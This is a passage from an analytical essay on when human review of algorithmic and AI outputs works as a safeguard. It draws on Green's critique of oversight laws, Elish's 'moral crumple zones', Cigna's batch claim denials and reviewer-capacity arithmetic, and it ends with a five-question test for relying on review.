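A law office could still borrow the idea by writing down which updates it will accept, which test each must pass and what happens if one fails. The plan works only if the office knows when an update happens. A manufacturer that retrains its own software always knows this, but an office that rents a language model may have to rely on the supplier's notice and its own weekly sample.

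## Where human review fails as a safeguard

An office can find out whether its reviewers catch too few mistakes by planting errors and sampling live work. Laws that mandate human review seldom require such evidence. They are mostly based on the assumption that a person with authority over a tool will notice when it is wrong. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that this assumption is false and that rules based on it do harm.

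### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument runs as follows:

1. These policies let agencies use risky tools as long as a person oversees the decisions.
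2. People cannot reliably do this.
3. The policies therefore make flawed tools look safe without making them safer.
4. They also move blame from the leaders and vendors responsible for the tool to the staff who operate it.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Green's evidence for this claim comes largely from studies of predictions and matches. For example, police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release people, which increased detention.

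The evidence is more mixed than Green suggests. The Wisconsin judge in the bail experiment was more accurate than the recommendations, and the law students who reviewed debt cases caught most of their assistant's mistakes. Green's claim is strongest for risk scores, because a reviewer can't look up a defendant's future conduct, and weakest for outputs such as citations, which can be compared with a source. It would be safer to presume that reviewers are unreliable until a test shows otherwise. This weaker claim still supports his argument, because he found no policy that requires such a test before an agency starts using a tool.

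Green uses *State v. Loomis* (2016) to show how oversight can give false reassurance. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It required a list of concerns about the tool to accompany the score and trusted judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

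Green considers this reasoning circular. If the score can't change a sentence, courts have no reason to use it, and if it can, a warning doesn't make it more accurate. The court could reply that a score might change the sentence in a few close cases without deciding any case alone. But Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight, which suggests people find it hard to limit a score's influence.

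He describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated further, but the department's leaders had chosen to use such an unreliable tool.

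Green also objects that human review can't settle whether an agency should use a tool at all, a problem that would remain even if reviewers were perfect. Some critics, for example, oppose police face recognition because it expands surveillance, and a reviewer who removed every false match would make that surveillance more effective.

### The operator who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure falls on the human operator closest to it, even when that person had limited control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

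One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored repeated problems with clogged filters and the designers had left out the indicator the operators needed.

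Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the blame they received exceeded the control they had. Comparing blame with control also helps separate the cases in the legal record. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* could have looked up every citation before filing, so he was not a crumple zone. An official with two minutes to review a disability claim and 40 pages of medical records is much closer to one, because his office has made him responsible for errors he has no time to find.

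### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the health insurer Cigna refused some claims as not medically necessary. Many US states require a doctor to review such refusals. Cigna's software flagged tests and treatments that did not match the diagnoses for which the company accepted them, and company doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. According to internal records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

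One of these claims was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test had confirmed that he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his file and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the process, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. But patients could still be left with the bill. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. In its answer to a later lawsuit,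 Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". PxDx is much simpler than a language model, but a signature on its output raises the same question about whether anyone checked it.

Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. ProPublica later described a congressional letter that cited a reversal rate of about 80% for requests to approve treatment in advance, which is a different process.

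Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Courthouse News. He let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. Cigna's policies indicated that a "medical director" would decide what was medically necessary. The company argued that it had discretion to interpret the plan terms as permitting the algorithm, but Drozd found that interpretation an abuse of discretion, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed*. A judge assumes at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so Drozd did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done.

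By late August 2026, two of the six named plaintiffs remained. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients, with Cigna's response due in January 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna was under way in Connecticut.

The case can't show whether doctors can catch such errors, because former employees say the doctors never saw the patients' records. It better supports Green's point about false reassurance, since a doctor's signature made an automatic refusal look like a medical decision. Elish's account fits only partly. The reporters named individual doctors who had little say in the design of the process, but the patients sued the company despite the doctors' signatures.

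### More outputs than anyone can read

Cigna's doctors would have needed about 50,000 hours to spend ten minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, or two months of full-time work for roughly 160 doctors. At the same pace, an office with 10,000 outputs a day would need 1,667 hours of review daily, or about 222 reviewers each working seven and a half hours without a break.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as a formula. If *V* is the number of outputs, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the reviewers' available time, then full review is possible only if:

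*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

If the office has 20 reviewers, *C* is 9,000 minutes a day, but reviewing every output properly takes 100,000. The reviewers can either review 9% of the outputs properly or spend 54 seconds on each one.

Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, hiring enough reviewers to double an otherwise fixed capacity postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth, for example by limiting how much each person can submit, postpones it for longer. In 2026 arXiv set a limit of two submissions a month. Such limits also delay people with good work. Naito's model is theoretical and uses assumed growth rates. It applies to courts, journals and patent offices, where anyone can submit more, but not to a hospital whose number of scans depends on its number of patients.

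Naito also cites evidence from patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. With less time, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

### Too few people who can judge the output

Some outputs, such as the specialised proofs among OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, need reviewers with rare knowledge, and more money may not produce such reviewers quickly. If only six people can assess these proofs and each needs two weeks per proof, they can review about 12 a month working full time. A general mathematician could check the layout and references, but her approval would be weak evidence that the argument is right.

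The shortage of qualified reviewers matters less where a machine can do the checking. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts software, where a program can often test the output and errors surface quickly, with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess it. Law firms may worsen the shortage if they give junior lawyers' work to AI tools, because many lawyers learn to recognise a bad argument by doing that work.

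### When the tool errs less than its reviewer

Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it. Green takes this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it one of the "ironies of automation". Staff in this position add more errors than they remove when the algorithm's error rate is below the break-even rate.

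A reviewer who is less accurate than the tool can still be useful if her answer doesn't automatically override the tool's. Suppose a tool is wrong in 1% of yes-or-no decisions and a reviewer, who decides without seeing its answer, is wrong in 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 5.9% of cases, and the tool is right in about 84% of those. If her answer always prevails, the error rate rises from 1% to 5%. If a more careful panel settles every disagreement correctly, the error rate falls to 0.05%, because only the cases that both got wrong remain. In practice, the gain will be smaller because their mistakes will overlap more than this and the panel will make some of its own. This arrangement also requires paying someone to decide every case independently.

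A tool can make more errors even as its error rate falls. If the rate halves from 2% to 1% while the tool's output triples from 10,000 to 30,000, the number of wrong outputs rises from 200 to 300. Naito uses this kind of reasoning to reject nominal oversight of accurate tools. But the comparison has to include what would have happened without the tool. If people would have decided the same 30,000 cases with a 5% error rate, they would have made 1,500 mistakes.

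### What a person adds besides accuracy

Even an imperfect reviewer gives a court someone to question. Judges made the Delaware partner and the lawyer in *Flycatcher* explain themselves and could punish them, whereas nobody can cross-examine or suspend a chatbot. Knowing they may have to answer for their work may also make people more careful, as it did for the students in the flight simulation who had to account for their accuracy. Green proposes holding the agency's leaders responsible for choosing the tool. The two approaches can be combined, but both are fair only if the person held responsible had enough control to prevent the harm. A lawyer who can open every case has that control, but a doctor who signs batches without seeing the files may not.

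People may also be owed a human decision even if it is no more accurate. A parent who could lose custody of a child may want to speak to someone who can understand her reasons and has to respond to them. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and individual circumstances need human judgment, and cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. The claim to a human decision is probably the best reason to keep people in some decisions even if a tool outperforms them. But it requires a person to make the decision, or at least consider it seriously, and a reviewer who signs off in 1.2 seconds does not hear the parent's case or make the decision more accurate.

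A reviewer can also notice information that the tool never received. PxDx compared a diagnosis with a procedure, and former Cigna doctors said the claims sent for denial lacked even the patient's race and gender. Someone who opened van Terheyden's file could have seen why his doctor ordered the test. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Reviewers can do this only if they have information the tool lacked and time to consider it.

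### Whether better design would solve the problem

Many failures of review may come from poor design rather than human limits. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. They also distinguish three levels of effectiveness, from least to most demanding: taking over when a tool fails openly, finding errors in outputs that look normal, and having the person and tool together outperform either alone. An office might wrongly claim the third level when it has achieved only the first.

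The debt-case experiment gives the design argument some support. Green agrees that research could improve oversight, but he leaves open by how much and doubts that training can remove automation bias. Gaube and colleagues concede that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible. An office that blames design for its failures should fix the design and measure the results before it relies on its reviewers again.

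### What other safeguards can catch

Green would replace blanket oversight rules with a decision about whether to use each tool. An agency would have to justify in writing why the tool suits the task and show by experiment that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He suggests starting the experiments with laypeople, who are cheaper to study, then testing the practitioners who will use the tool. This order is sensible, although the share of errors laypeople catch may not predict well how many practitioners will catch.

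Each of the alternatives to review has blind spots of its own.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of fitness before use | A tool that is too inaccurate for the task, or reviewers who cannot correct it | A mistake in a particular case, or a later decline |
| Outputs a machine can check | Every breach of a rule that someone has written exactly, such as a broken step in a proof | A bad rule, or a fact that nobody supplied |
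| Independent audit | Patterns across many cases, such as refusals signed in seconds | Harm that has already happened, or conduct that left no record |
| Working right of appeal | Mistakes that the affected person notices and can contest | Mistakes nobody notices, and mistakes in that person's favour |
| Narrower use | Harm from the tasks taken away from the tool | Errors in the tasks it still does |
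| Not using the tool | All errors and injustices that the tool would cause | Errors and delays by the people who do the work instead |

Cigna's process shows the limits of a machine check. The software may have applied its list perfectly, but the list was wrong for van Terheyden. The reporters exposed the process through something close to an independent audit, for which they needed internal spreadsheets. A regulator with a right to those records could have found the same pattern years earlier, since Cigna had used the system for more than a decade.

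Appeals were a weak safeguard too. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If, for illustration, 10% of the 300,000 refusals were wrong and the people affected appealed at that same rate, only 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong refusals would be appealed. People who appealed could still lose, as van Terheyden did on his first appeal. An effective appeal process needs a reviewer who reads the file and did not make the first decision, and it must be easy enough for people to use over a bill of a few hundred dollars.

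Using PxDx more narrowly would probably have helped most. Cigna said the software allowed it to approve correctly coded claims automatically. It could have used PxDx only for that and sent every mismatch to a doctor with the patient's file. This would have cost money. When Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying the claim would usually have been cheaper. Patients would have gained, though the plan would have paid for some unnecessary tests.

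Refusing to use a tool also has drawbacks. In the debt cases, court staff without AI had already approved judgments with major defects. Green would reserve outright bans for uses that violate basic rights. For everything else, he asks how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. He would rely mostly on the tool where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and have people decide alone where the tool is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot. In the remaining cases, he would leave decisions to people unless experiments show that the tool improves those decisions.

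### A test for relying on review

An office can decide how much to rely on its reviewers by answering five questions about each kind of error that matters:

1. Can the reviewer see evidence, apart from the tool's own answer, that would reveal the error?
2. Does she have the knowledge to judge that evidence?
3. Does she have time? Multiply the number of outputs by the minutes a proper check takes, and compare the result with her working hours.
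4. Can she change the output, or stop it, without being punished for slowing the work down?
5. Has anyone measured how many of the tool's errors she catches and how many correct outputs she spoils?

If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, the office should not count the review as a safeguard against that error. If all five answers are yes and the remaining errors are below the limit the office set beforehand, review can be the main safeguard. If nobody has measured the reviewer's performance, or too many errors remain, review can be only one of several safeguards. The fifth question does not apply to simple lookups. For example, a solo lawyer who opens every case and records the page she relied on does not need a test with seeded errors to show that the cases exist.

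| Review | Error that matters | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer opens all 60 cited cases and reads the relevant passages | An invented or misrepresented case | Main safeguard |
| The same lawyer reads only the cited cases | A contrary case the tool left out | None, unless she also searches for one |
| A mathematician compares a Lean statement with the intended theorem | A proof of the wrong theorem | One of several, alongside Lean's check of the steps |
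| A pharmacologist approves predicted doses with no other data on the child's blood level | A prediction that is 30% too low | None, unless the result is implausible enough for her to notice |
| An official signs 200 benefit decisions a day | A wrong refusal that depends on a long medical file | None |

A reviewer may be able to catch one error in a document but not another, as in the lawyer's case. If review can't catch a serious error, the office needs another safeguard that can catch it before the harm becomes irreversible. If it can't find one, it should not use the tool for that decision.
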